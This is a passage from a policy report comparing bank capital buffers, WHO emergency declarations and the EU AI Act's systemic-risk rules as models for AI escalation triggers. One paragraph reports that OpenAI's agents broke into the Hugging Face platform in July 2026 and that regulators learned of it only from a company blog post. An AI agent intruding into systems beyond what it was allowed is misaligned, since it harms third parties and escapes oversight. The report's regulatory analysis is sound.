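Some countries mainly converted existing requirements into a form they could release. The Dutch central bank lowered a separate 3% buffer for the three largest banks in 2020 and promised the 2% neutral rate in return. It expected those banks' total requirement to stay about the same. The UK offset its increase from 1% to 2% with reductions elsewhere. Most of the other countries did not offset the new rate, so their banks had to hold more capital.

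Hong Kong had to amend its law in 2023 so that the buffer could be set above zero without excessive credit growth. A trigger written around one danger can prevent officials from responding to another, even when the same tool would help with both. A weakness of the neutral rate is that a buffer that is nearly always in place starts to resemble a permanent capital requirement. Its advantage depends on whether authorities release it when they should, and they have little experience of this because most built up these buffers after the pandemic.

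### Reluctance or a low reading?

Officials have an incentive to wait before raising a buffer. Banks and borrowers bear the cost immediately, while the benefit comes in a crisis that may be years away or may never happen. Uncertainty about the trend also gives officials a defensible reason not to act. If these pressures are strong, officials with guided discretion will raise buffers too rarely, since explaining a zero rate is easier than imposing a new requirement on every bank.

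The low rates before 2020 are consistent with this bias towards inaction, but the guide itself may have been at zero, because a long boom raises the trend. In the UK figures, the trend rose from 110% in early 1999 to 150% in mid-2009. If the credit ratio had then fallen to 140%, the gap would have been about −10 points and the guide zero, even though 140% would still have been a record in mid-2006.

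The gap was negative in both Britain and the United States for most of the 2010s, so the Federal Reserve's zero rate matched the guide and the Bank of England's 1% rate was above it. The American case is weak evidence that regulators failed to act on the indicator, and the British case is evidence against this.

Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities follow neither the Basel guide nor the variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. This shows that authorities use their discretion, but they can use it to set a buffer above the guide as well as below it. Better evidence of bias would be that authorities often set lower rates than a positive guide implied and rarely set higher ones, when the other indicators didn't justify the difference.

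It is plausible but unproven that authorities are biased towards inaction. Many had little or nothing to release in 2020, but it is unclear how much of this was due to reluctance and how much to an indicator that stayed low after the previous boom. A positive neutral rate helps in both cases, because the buffer stays in place if officials do nothing. An AI law could copy this by imposing a light duty, such as regular reporting, from the start and using the indicator only to decide when to add heavier duties.

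## How the WHO declares an international health emergency and how declarations have fared

Financial authorities can start from the credit-to-GDP gap, even if they then depart from it, but the WHO's Director-General has no comparable number for deciding when to declare an emergency. The International Health Regulations (IHR), which nearly every country has joined, define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through the spread of disease and could require a coordinated international response. Many outbreaks fit that description, but Directors-General have declared only nine emergencies since 2009, most recently in May 2026.

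### What a country has to report

The country where an outbreak occurs must first decide whether to tell the WHO about it. Annex 2 of the Regulations contains the rules for this, and the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the current text. Annex 2 puts outbreaks into three groups:

- A country must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS).
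- It must put any outbreak of certain other diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, through a set of four questions.
- It must do the same with any other event that might concern other countries, even if nobody knows the cause.

The country must notify the WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
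3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

None of these questions has a numerical threshold. Under the accompanying guidance, countries consider, for example, whether the number of cases is high for that place, time and population. If a remote district that has cholera every rainy season sees its usual number of cases, the answers are probably all no, and the country has nothing to report. If the district has five times the usual number and lies beside a busy border crossing, the impact is serious and the disease could spread abroad, so the country must notify the WHO.

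The fourth question is about how other countries might react. Inquiries from foreign officials or the international media count towards a yes, so an outbreak that is otherwise only unusual can become notifiable because people in other countries are worried about it.

The list of four diseases leaves no room for this kind of judgment. A government cannot avoid reporting smallpox by arguing that one case isn't serious. Some proposed escalation criteria for AI borrow this approach, but such a list covers only dangers that somebody has seen before. The WHO first learned of COVID-19 as a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause, its Director-General recalled at a press conference (WHO, 2023). The 2024 amendments name such clusters among the events that countries must assess using the four questions.

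National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 hours to notify the WHO. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it must ask the government to verify the report, and the government has 24 hours to reply. A government may turn down the WHO's offer to help assess the risk. If it does, and the danger is great enough, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. Before the 2024 amendments, the wording was "may" instead of "should".

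These deadlines help only if a country can detect an outbreak. Patel and George, in *Updating the International Health Regulations*, cite a survey in which two thirds of countries did not meet the IHR's minimum standards for surveillance and response. They attribute this mostly to a lack of money rather than indifference.

Most notifications do not lead to a declaration. In May 2026 Britain notified the WHO of hantavirus on a cruise ship. The WHO (2026) counted 11 cases and three deaths, judged the global risk to be low and did not declare an emergency.

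### One official and an advisory committee

The Director-General alone decides whether an event is a PHEIC, but first consults the government of the affected country. If they agree that it is one, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee what to recommend. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is a PHEIC.

The Director-General selects the committee's members from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one expert nominated by an affected country. That country's government can present its views to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting. The committee deliberates in private, and the Regulations do not specify how it should vote.

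The Director-General must consider five things: information from the affected countries, Annex 2, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread, and interference with international traffic. The Regulations assign no weights to these factors, much as the Dodd-Frank Act assigns none to the ten factors FSOC must consider.

This procedure resembles guided discretion, with advice from an expert committee in place of a published indicator. The Director-General may reject the advice but must send the committee's views to every government, so outsiders can see when the decision differs from the advice. The advice is less independent than an indicator would be, because the Director-General chooses the committee's members.

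### Advice that expires, and no appeal

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travelers for fever or isolating patients. These recommendations are non-binding and expire after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but not past the second World Health Assembly (the annual meeting of the WHO's member states) after the declaration.

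A declaration has no expiry date. It lasts until the Director-General decides, after hearing from the committee and the affected countries, that the event no longer meets the definition. Recommendations have a time limit but can be renewed. Polio has been an emergency since 2014, and Directors-General have kept issuing recommendations for it, each time determining that the emergency continues. The WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* shows how routine these renewals have become.

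Countries may go further than the WHO recommends, as long as they do not restrict traffic more than they need to. A country that turns away travelers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours unless the WHO had recommended the measure. The WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot penalize it. Countries have often restricted travel and trade after a declaration, against the WHO's advice. The main harm to the affected country therefore comes from other countries' reactions, not from any duty that the declaration creates.

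A government that opposes a declaration can argue against it during the 48-hour consultation and before the committee, and it can later propose ending the emergency. It cannot appeal to a court. The nearest equivalent is a provision that sends disputes between the WHO and a country to the World Health Assembly, but it does not provide for annulling a declaration or suspending it in the meantime. A country that objects to another's travel ban can request consultations with that country, but arbitration is possible only if both have accepted it.

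MetLife had 14 months to argue its case to FSOC before the council proposed designating it, while a country facing a WHO emergency declaration may have two days. The WHO can act this fast partly because its declaration imposes no binding duty on that country. An AI trigger that imposed heavy duties on a company would probably need more procedure than the WHO's, at least after the duties took effect.

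### Nine declarations in 17 years

| Event | Declared | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | April 25, 2009 | August 10, 2010 |
| Polio | May 5, 2014 | Still in force |
| Ebola in West Africa | August 8, 2014 | March 29, 2016 |
| Zika virus | February 1, 2016 | November 18, 2016 |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | July 17, 2019 | June 26, 2020 |
| COVID-19 | January 30, 2020 | May 5, 2023 |
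| Mpox | July 23, 2022 | May 11, 2023 |
| Mpox, a second time | August 14, 2024 | September 5, 2025 |
| Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus | May 17, 2026 | Still in force |

The seven emergencies that have ended lasted between about 10 and 39 months, with a median of about 13. The COVID-19 emergency was the longest, at more than 39 months, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO declares end to COVID global health emergency* (2023). Other events never became emergencies. Committees considered Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, ten times between 2013 and 2015, and yellow fever in 2016, without advising a declaration for either.

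West Africa's Ebola outbreak shows the harm that a late declaration can do. Guinea reported the outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until August, after the virus had reached Nigeria. More than 11,000 people died. Many Africans concluded that the WHO had waited until richer parts of the world felt threatened.

### Swine flu and the charge of overreaction

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first PHEIC within days of laboratories identifying a new influenza virus in North America. The WHO did not publish a vote count and kept the names of all committee members except the chair secret.

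The declaration itself caused little controversy. According to Villarreal's *Pandemic*, an essay on how international law should define that word, critics objected to a separate decision. On June 11, 2009, Chan declared phase 6, the top of a six-level scale for influenza pandemics. Some governments had signed contracts that obliged them to buy vaccines once the WHO did so.

The phases measured how widely a virus was spreading, not how ill it made people. Most H1N1 patients recovered easily, and many countries were left with vaccines they didn't need. Politicians in the Council of Europe, a European human rights body, accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger, and journalists found that drug companies had paid some of the experts who shaped its influenza guidance. In 2011, a review commissioned by the WHO found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticized the WHO's secrecy and the lack of any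 measure of severity.

Whether this was a false alarm depends on whether it is judged by the virus's spread or its severity. The virus did spread around the world, as predicted. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but epidemiologists later estimated that roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people died in the first year. That toll is comparable to seasonal influenza's, though the victims were much younger.

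The problem was that governments had tied a large purchase, suited to a severe pandemic, to the WHO's six-phase scale, which measured only spread. The WHO later dropped the phases. An AI trigger could go wrong in the same way if it used the share of research done by AI to activate duties meant for a dangerous acceleration.

### Ebola in Congo, declined three times

The Democratic Republic of the Congo reported an Ebola outbreak in its northeast on August 1, 2018. On October 17, 2018, April 12, 2019, and June 14, 2019, the Emergency Committee advised against declaring an international health emergency, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed its advice each time. The official statements included the committee's view but no vote counts.

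In April the committee saw a high risk of regional spread but thought that a declaration would bring "no added benefit". By the June meeting, infected people had crossed into Uganda. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but found that it did not meet the criteria for a PHEIC. On July 17, after a case appeared in Goma, a transport hub on the Rwandan border, the committee advised declaring a PHEIC. By then more than 1,600 people had died.

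Villarreal calls the April reasoning contradictory, which seems right given the definition of a PHEIC. The definition requires a risk to other countries and a potential need for coordination. It does not require that the disease has already crossed a border or that a declaration would help.

The committee did have a practical reason for holding back. Its acting chair said in June that there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because neighboring countries might close their borders and disrupt both trade and the medical response. The Regulations partly support this reasoning, since they aim to avoid unnecessary interference with traffic and trade and require the Director-General to consider the risk of such interference.

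The Emergency Committee weighed the costs and benefits of a declaration under a definition that mentions neither, and no judge could review the result. FSOC, in contrast, refused to consider the cost of designating MetLife, and a judge ruled that it had to. A law for AI should probably say whether officials must consider costs and benefits, because they will otherwise decide that themselves.

### COVID-19, a split committee and a week's delay

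The committee met about COVID-19 on January 22 and 23, 2020, and split almost evenly over whether the outbreak was an emergency. Devex's *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency* reported that members cited limited information about how severe the disease was and how easily it spread. There were 25 reported deaths and fewer than 1,000 confirmed cases. Tedros did not declare an emergency.

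The committee met again on January 30 and this time agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC, which Tedros declared the same day. By then there were almost 8,000 confirmed cases, all but 98 of them in China, according to *Cross-Country Comparison of Public Awareness, Rumors, and Behavioral Responses*. The count had risen about eightfold in a week, doubling every two to three days. Part of the increase probably came from testing that detected earlier infections. Still, a danger growing this fast gets much worse while a committee waits for better evidence. An emergency committee for AI research could face the same choice between acting early and waiting if automation suddenly accelerated.

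Patel and George call the declaration late and say it is widely accepted that the delay wasted valuable time. An extra week would have mattered if governments had been ready to act on it, but many were not. On March 11, almost six weeks after the declaration, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. By then the disease had reached 114 countries, with more than 118,000 confirmed infections. Villarreal notes that several governments cited this statement when they declared their own emergencies, although the Regulations did not define "pandemic" at the time and using the word created no duties.

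A declaration on January 23 would probably not have changed much in countries that did so little after the declaration on January 30. The bigger failure was that the declaration did not lead governments to act.

### Mpox, and a Director-General who overruled the majority

Mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, began spreading outside Africa in the spring of 2022, mostly among men who had sex with men. The committee met on June 23 and advised against a declaration, although some members disagreed. When it met again on July 21, reported cases had grown from about 3,000 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75, with five deaths. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one.

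Tedros declared an emergency on July 23, although the committee had not reached a consensus and most of its members opposed a declaration. He publicly went through the five considerations in the Regulations and explained that the virus had spread rapidly around the world in ways experts understood too little. This is the only time a Director-General has departed from the committee's advice.

This is a good example of discretion that outsiders could check, because they knew what the committee thought, how it had divided and why Tedros disagreed. At FSOC, a minority of members can only block a designation. A single decision-maker can act on a minority view, which reduces the risk of missing an emergency but gives the public less protection against one person's poor judgment. In this case, the low number of deaths supported the majority, while the rapid spread supported Tedros.

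### Two alarms in two days

A different strain of mpox spread in central and eastern Africa in 2024. On August 13, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, declared a public health emergency of continental security. This was the agency's first use of a power it had gained in 2022. The WHO declared a PHEIC the next day.

Africa CDC gained the power to declare emergencies partly because of anger over West Africa's Ebola outbreak and the unequal distribution of vaccines during COVID-19. Its director, Jean Kaseya, wanted Africa to be able to act without relying on the WHO. Having a second body that can declare emergencies can help prevent outbreaks from being missed, because one body may act on an outbreak that the other neglects. The European Union has had a similar power since 2022.

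Africa CDC may have put pressure on the WHO, but the one-day gap between their declarations is weak evidence of this, since Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene his committee. The two organizations published a joint response plan in September with a single budget. Neither had enough money of its own to supply vaccines and treatment quickly, and a second declaration did not change that.

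The legal basis for Africa CDC's declaration is also thin. Its statute requires close consultation with the affected countries but does not define the emergency or give criteria for declaring one. During the outbreak, a group of 20 experts supplied a definition and criteria in nine areas, including severity, transmission and the effect on health systems. The next group could choose different criteria, which is useful in a new kind of crisis but prevents countries from knowing in advance what would count as an emergency.

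### A declaration before the committee met

On May 15, 2026, a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in samples from northeastern Congo, according to the WHO's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Tedros declared an emergency on May 17 after consulting the health ministers of Congo and Uganda. He told the World Health Assembly that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. In the previous Congolese emergency, the declaration came 350 days after the outbreak was announced.

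The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) went through the criteria one by one. The Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the real outbreak was much larger. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. Two infected travelers had already reached Uganda's capital, Kampala, with no apparent link between them. Unlike the committee in April 2019, the WHO tied its reasons to the definition.

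It is less clear whether Tedros followed the Regulations exactly. If the Director-General and the affected governments agree that an emergency exists, Article 12 requires the Director-General to seek the committee's views on recommendations, which suggests that the declaration can come before the committee's advice. But the same article lists that advice among the things the Director-General must consider when deciding, and the WHO's statement did not mention any. The question soon stopped mattering in practice, because the committee met on May 19 and agreed with the declaration. The WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) reports that the committee also agreed that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, which is a new and higher level of alarm.

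The order of events resembled FSOC's emergency procedure, in which the hearing can follow the designation. FSOC has never used that procedure to designate a nonbank firm.

The fast declaration did not end the outbreak quickly. By November 17, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The death toll was more than twice that of the 2018–2020 outbreak, for which doctors had a vaccine. The WHO called insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks before November 17, 452 happened outside treatment centers, which means many patients were still not getting care in time.

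Other countries did better. When the committee met in August, Uganda had found no new cases since July 16, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), though the committee expressed grave concern about Congo. Kenya and Nigeria later had cases, but by mid-November both were counting down the 42 days they needed without a new case. The early alarm could have helped neighboring countries prepare, or they could have done better because they had fewer cases and less fighting.

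Most of the avoidable delay seems to have come before the laboratory result. There were 80 suspected deaths by May 16, so the virus must have been spreading for some time. The WHO warned in its recommendations that GeneXpert, a rapid testing system, cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. Authorities can shorten a decision from 350 days to two and still act late if their tests are designed to detect a different threat.

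### Are the decisions consistent?

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020), Mullen, Potter and colleagues read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, including some that the WHO never declared emergencies. For each statement, they recorded which of the three criteria (an extraordinary event, a risk to other countries, and a need for a coordinated response) the committee had relied on and how it explained its decision. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and did not say which ones an outbreak had met.

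The study covers the published reasons, which may be less consistent than the private discussions behind them. Some inconsistency is also unavoidable in so few decisions about diseases that no single scale would rank in an obvious order. H1N1 spread quickly but was usually mild, Zika killed few people but caused severe brain damage in newborns, and Ebola kills a large share of those it infects.

Even so, a government trying to predict the next decision has to rely on the published reasons. FSOC lost the MetLife case partly because it contradicted its own guidance. The WHO's committees have contradicted themselves with no such consequence, and no formal mechanism forces the next committee to explain why it reads the criteria differently.

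### Do declarations change anything?

A declaration can work through national law. A country could provide, for example, that its health ministry gains extra powers as soon as the WHO declares a PHEIC. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states' inclusion of public health* (2024) looked for such links in national legislation and found that only 16% of countries' laws mentioned a PHEIC at all, while 37.5% mentioned a pandemic. (The study's abstract gives the number of countries as 28, but 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number, and 37.5% of 48 is 18.)

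These figures are low for the WHO's main alert, and a law that mentions an international emergency may have no effect when the WHO declares one. But a government that can declare an emergency on its own authority may not need its legislation to mention the WHO's declaration. The figures help explain why the WHO's March 2020 statement that COVID-19 was a pandemic seemed to matter more than its earlier emergency declaration.

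A declaration can also change people's behavior. *Psychological and behavioral responses to the declaration of COVID-19 as a pandemic* (Liu, Mukhopadhyay and Yeung, 2022) surveyed 3,032 people in Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States around March 11, 2020, and compared answers from immediately before and after the pandemic statement. People became more worried that local healthcare could not cope, and more of them took preventive steps, including some that medical professionals did not recommend.

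The comparison assumes that nothing else important changed at the same time. That is doubtful in the United States, where President Trump announced restrictions on travel from Europe the same evening and the National Basketball Association suspended its season. Finding the same pattern in Hong Kong and Singapore makes the result more credible. But the study tested the effect of the word "pandemic", not of a PHEIC declaration. A test of the formal declaration would have to compare what people or governments did just before and just after January 30.

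The evidence that declarations cause useful action is therefore weak, although there is also little direct evidence that they don't. They can bring in money and attention, but these often come in response to the same bad news that prompted the declaration. The lesson for designers of AI triggers is that governments could ignore an international body's declaration of a dangerous acceleration in AI research unless their own laws already specified what it would activate.

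### The case for more than one level

For most of the time since 2009, the WHO could only declare an emergency or declare nothing. Critics, including Patel and George, argue that this puts very different outbreaks into one category. In January 2020, the divided committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

The expected-cost rule supports having more than one alert level, at least in theory, because a mild warning should have a lower threshold than a call for drastic measures. With only one level, authorities have to use the same threshold for both. A committee that could choose a middle level at its first meeting might not have to wait until its second to issue a warning.

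The argument assumes that the WHO controls the consequences of each alert level, but those depend on how other governments react. If they close their borders at a yellow alert as readily as at a red one, a false alarm does just as much harm. They could also ignore every level except the highest. A committee with more levels would also have more boundaries to argue over, and affected countries would have a reason to lobby for a lower one. A committee that reviewed the Regulations after COVID-19 advised against several layers of emergency, as Villarreal reports, and other scholars have criticized traffic-light systems.

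Even with six levels, the influenza scale caused trouble during the swine flu pandemic, mainly because governments had tied costly commitments to the top level, which did not measure severity. Adding levels would not have fixed that. Separate scales for spread and severity might have, but they would have been harder to explain to the public.

Governments also discussed letting the WHO declare regional emergencies. A committee advising them on the amendments questioned what this would add, since Directors-General had already declared PHEICs for outbreaks largely confined to one region.

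### The pandemic emergency

The member states eventually added a level at the top. Amendments that the World Health Assembly adopted on June 1, 2024, created the pandemic emergency, which is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
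- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

All four conditions must hold, but "high risk" is enough for the first three, so the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before a pandemic has happened. In ordinary usage, people usually call a disease a pandemic only after it has spread widely.

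The new "pandemic emergency" level adds little to the Director-General's legal powers. Most of the amended provisions, including the WHO's duty to help countries get vaccines and medicines, also apply to an ordinary PHEIC, and recommendations made at the new level are still only advice. The level's main benefit may be its name, because more national laws mention pandemics than PHEICs, although a law written for a "pandemic" may not cover a "pandemic emergency".

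The new level also would not have helped the committee in January 2020, which wanted a level below a PHEIC, because it can be declared only for an event that is already a PHEIC. The hardest early decision is still whether to declare a PHEIC.

The Bundibugyo outbreak was the first new emergency to test the "pandemic emergency" category. Tedros found in May that the outbreak did not qualify, and he reached the same conclusion after the committee's August meeting, as the WHO reported. The outbreak had clearly strained Congo's health system, but it had not spread widely within several countries, and that alone may have been enough to rule it out.

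Amendments to the Regulations bind every country that does not opt out. The WHO notified countries of the 2024 amendments on September 19, 2024, and most had until July 19, 2025, to reject them. On September 19, 2025, the amendments took effect for the countries that had not. Four countries that had rejected an earlier set of amendments had until March 2026 to object, and the new amendments were due to take effect for them on September 19, 2026.

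The United States rejected the 2024 amendments on July 18, 2025, a day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the wording was vague and that the changes threatened American sovereignty. The sovereignty complaint is at odds with the amended text, which defines the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and confirms each country's right to make its own health laws. The amendments also add some duties, such as cooperating on finance, but qualify them with references to national law and available resources. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, since phrases such as "equitable" action can be interpreted in many ways.

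Under the Regulations, an amendment does not take effect for a country that rejects it in time. The United States then left the WHO in January 2026. A declaration of a pandemic emergency would therefore have no formal standing in the world's largest economy, and the US government would decide for itself whether to respond.

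## How the EU designates AI models with systemic risk

Unlike the WHO's definition of an emergency, the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, uses a numerical threshold. It applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Such a model counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, shows otherwise. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below the threshold.

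### The compute presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can use benchmarks to establish that a model has them, but it can also presume so from the amount of computation used in training.

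A common estimate of that amount is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold. Doubling either figure raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

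The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute is useful because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also call it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Both points concern a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, but they apply equally to the higher threshold for systemic risk.

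Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Companies usually know in advance because they reserve computing power before a large training run, according to Recital 112, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can learn about a model before it exists, whereas FSOC studies firms that are already large and the WHO waits for an outbreak.

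When it notifies the Commission, the provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must reject these arguments if they are not "sufficiently substantiated". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue in particular that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. For example, a company that trained a model inefficiently could submit benchmark results far below those of the leading models.

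The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that ignored them while waiting has been in breach the whole time. MetLife, by contrast, had no new duties while it argued with FSOC.

### Designation by decision

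A threshold based on computation misses some models that could still do widespread harm. In the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, the examples include models that are risky because of their reach or their scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The Commission can designate such models individually. Springflod's *Annex XIII* (2024), a consultancy's copy of the legal text, lists the criteria it must take into account:

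1. the number of parameters
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the computation used for training, or related measures such as its cost or energy use
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
5. benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it has access to
6. its impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
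7. the number of registered end users

The annex does not weight these criteria. The first three measure how much went into the model, and only the fifth directly measures what the model can do.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts, but an alert doesn't oblige it to do so. The panel can't demand documents from a company itself, so it depends on the AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies these rules, for any evidence that companies have not published. Under the implementing rules reproduced by Springflod (2025), the panel sends its request to the office, which has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. The office must give reasons if it refuses.

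A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The provider must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. FSOC has to review its designations every year whether or not the company asks, so the EU puts more of the work on the company.

Article 52 allows this reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated individually. The total computation used to train a model never falls, so a model covered by the presumption could keep its status indefinitely if the Commission rejected its provider's original arguments. The clearest way for the model to lose that status would be for the Commission to raise the threshold.

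The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. As hardware improves and budgets grow, ordinary models exceed 10²⁵ operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. If the aim is to catch every model above some level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach a given capability level with less computation. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favors the first aim, but the European Commission's *Recital 111* gives some support to the second by calling for thresholds that are strong predictors of a model's capabilities and the associated risk.

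### Duties, enforcement and the record so far

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider whose model has systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

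These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. The Commission can also demand documents and corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

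The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As far as the public record shows, however, the Commission has not published the list of models that Article 52 requires, designated a model individually or ruled on a provider's rebuttal. Providers notify the Commission privately, so it may know much more than the public does. But without a list or any published decisions, outsiders can't tell whether the presumption covers the right models or how hard it is to rebut.

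The threshold is still 10²⁵, although *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes it as already under scrutiny for revision. In July 2026 the EU amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus but did not change Articles 51 and 52. Officials have at least looked into measures other than computation, since the Commission's research service published an outside study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

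An early test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高 (2026), in the Chinese news article *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission could not yet impose fines, but the duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year. It is unclear whether that duty covered this case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the model with the broadest confirmed role was one the company used only internally.

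### Is this the systemic risk of finance?

The Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model.

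In finance, EU law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. Both definitions concern damage that goes far beyond one company, but they differ in how the damage happens. A bank's failure is systemic because other institutions have lent to it or depend on its services, and they may fail in turn. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill a great many people without causing any other model or company to fail.

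If thousands of hospitals and lenders relied on the same cheap, aging model, a single fault could disrupt all of them at once. This is similar to what financial regulators worry about, but the Act's definition might not cover it because the risk is not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this limitation a conceptual error, arguing that research on systemic risk in finance has focused much more on how institutions interact than on the properties of any one of them. The Basel score reflects this focus in its categories for interconnectedness and substitutability, whereas Annex XIII counts users but has no criterion for either.

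Whether a risk counts as systemic depends largely on how one reads the word "specific". On a strict reading, a type of risk is systemic only if older models don't pose it, which would exclude almost everything, including disinformation and help with cyberattacks. On a loose reading, the risk only has to come from capabilities that advanced models have, even if older ones share them. Hacker and colleagues would prefer something like the loose reading but conclude that the law supports a middle one, under which the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater. The risks of automated AI research would probably pass that test, given how quickly the success rates of OpenAI's agents rose during 2026.

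The definition is also relative, like the Basel score, because it refers to the "most advanced" models. Hacker and colleagues warn that a model could lose its status merely because its competitors had improved, even though it was as dangerous as before. The compute presumption reduces this problem because 10²⁵ is a fixed number. But as newer models become more advanced, the provider of an older model has a stronger argument for rebutting the presumption.

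These similarities don't show that the Act's drafters borrowed from financial regulation. Hacker and colleagues trace the term "systemic risk" through decades of financial law and compare the definitions, but they cite no drafting document that links Articles 51 and 52 to FSOC, the Basel Committee or any other financial body. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel, since it imposes systemic-risk duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), product safety law is the better-documented influence. That law generally applies when a company puts a product on the market, which creates a difficulty for automated research.

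### Models that never leave the company

The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when the provider places the model on the EU market, and its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. Read literally, these provisions would let a company train a model far above the threshold and use it for AI research for years, with no duties to the Commission as long as it never released the model.

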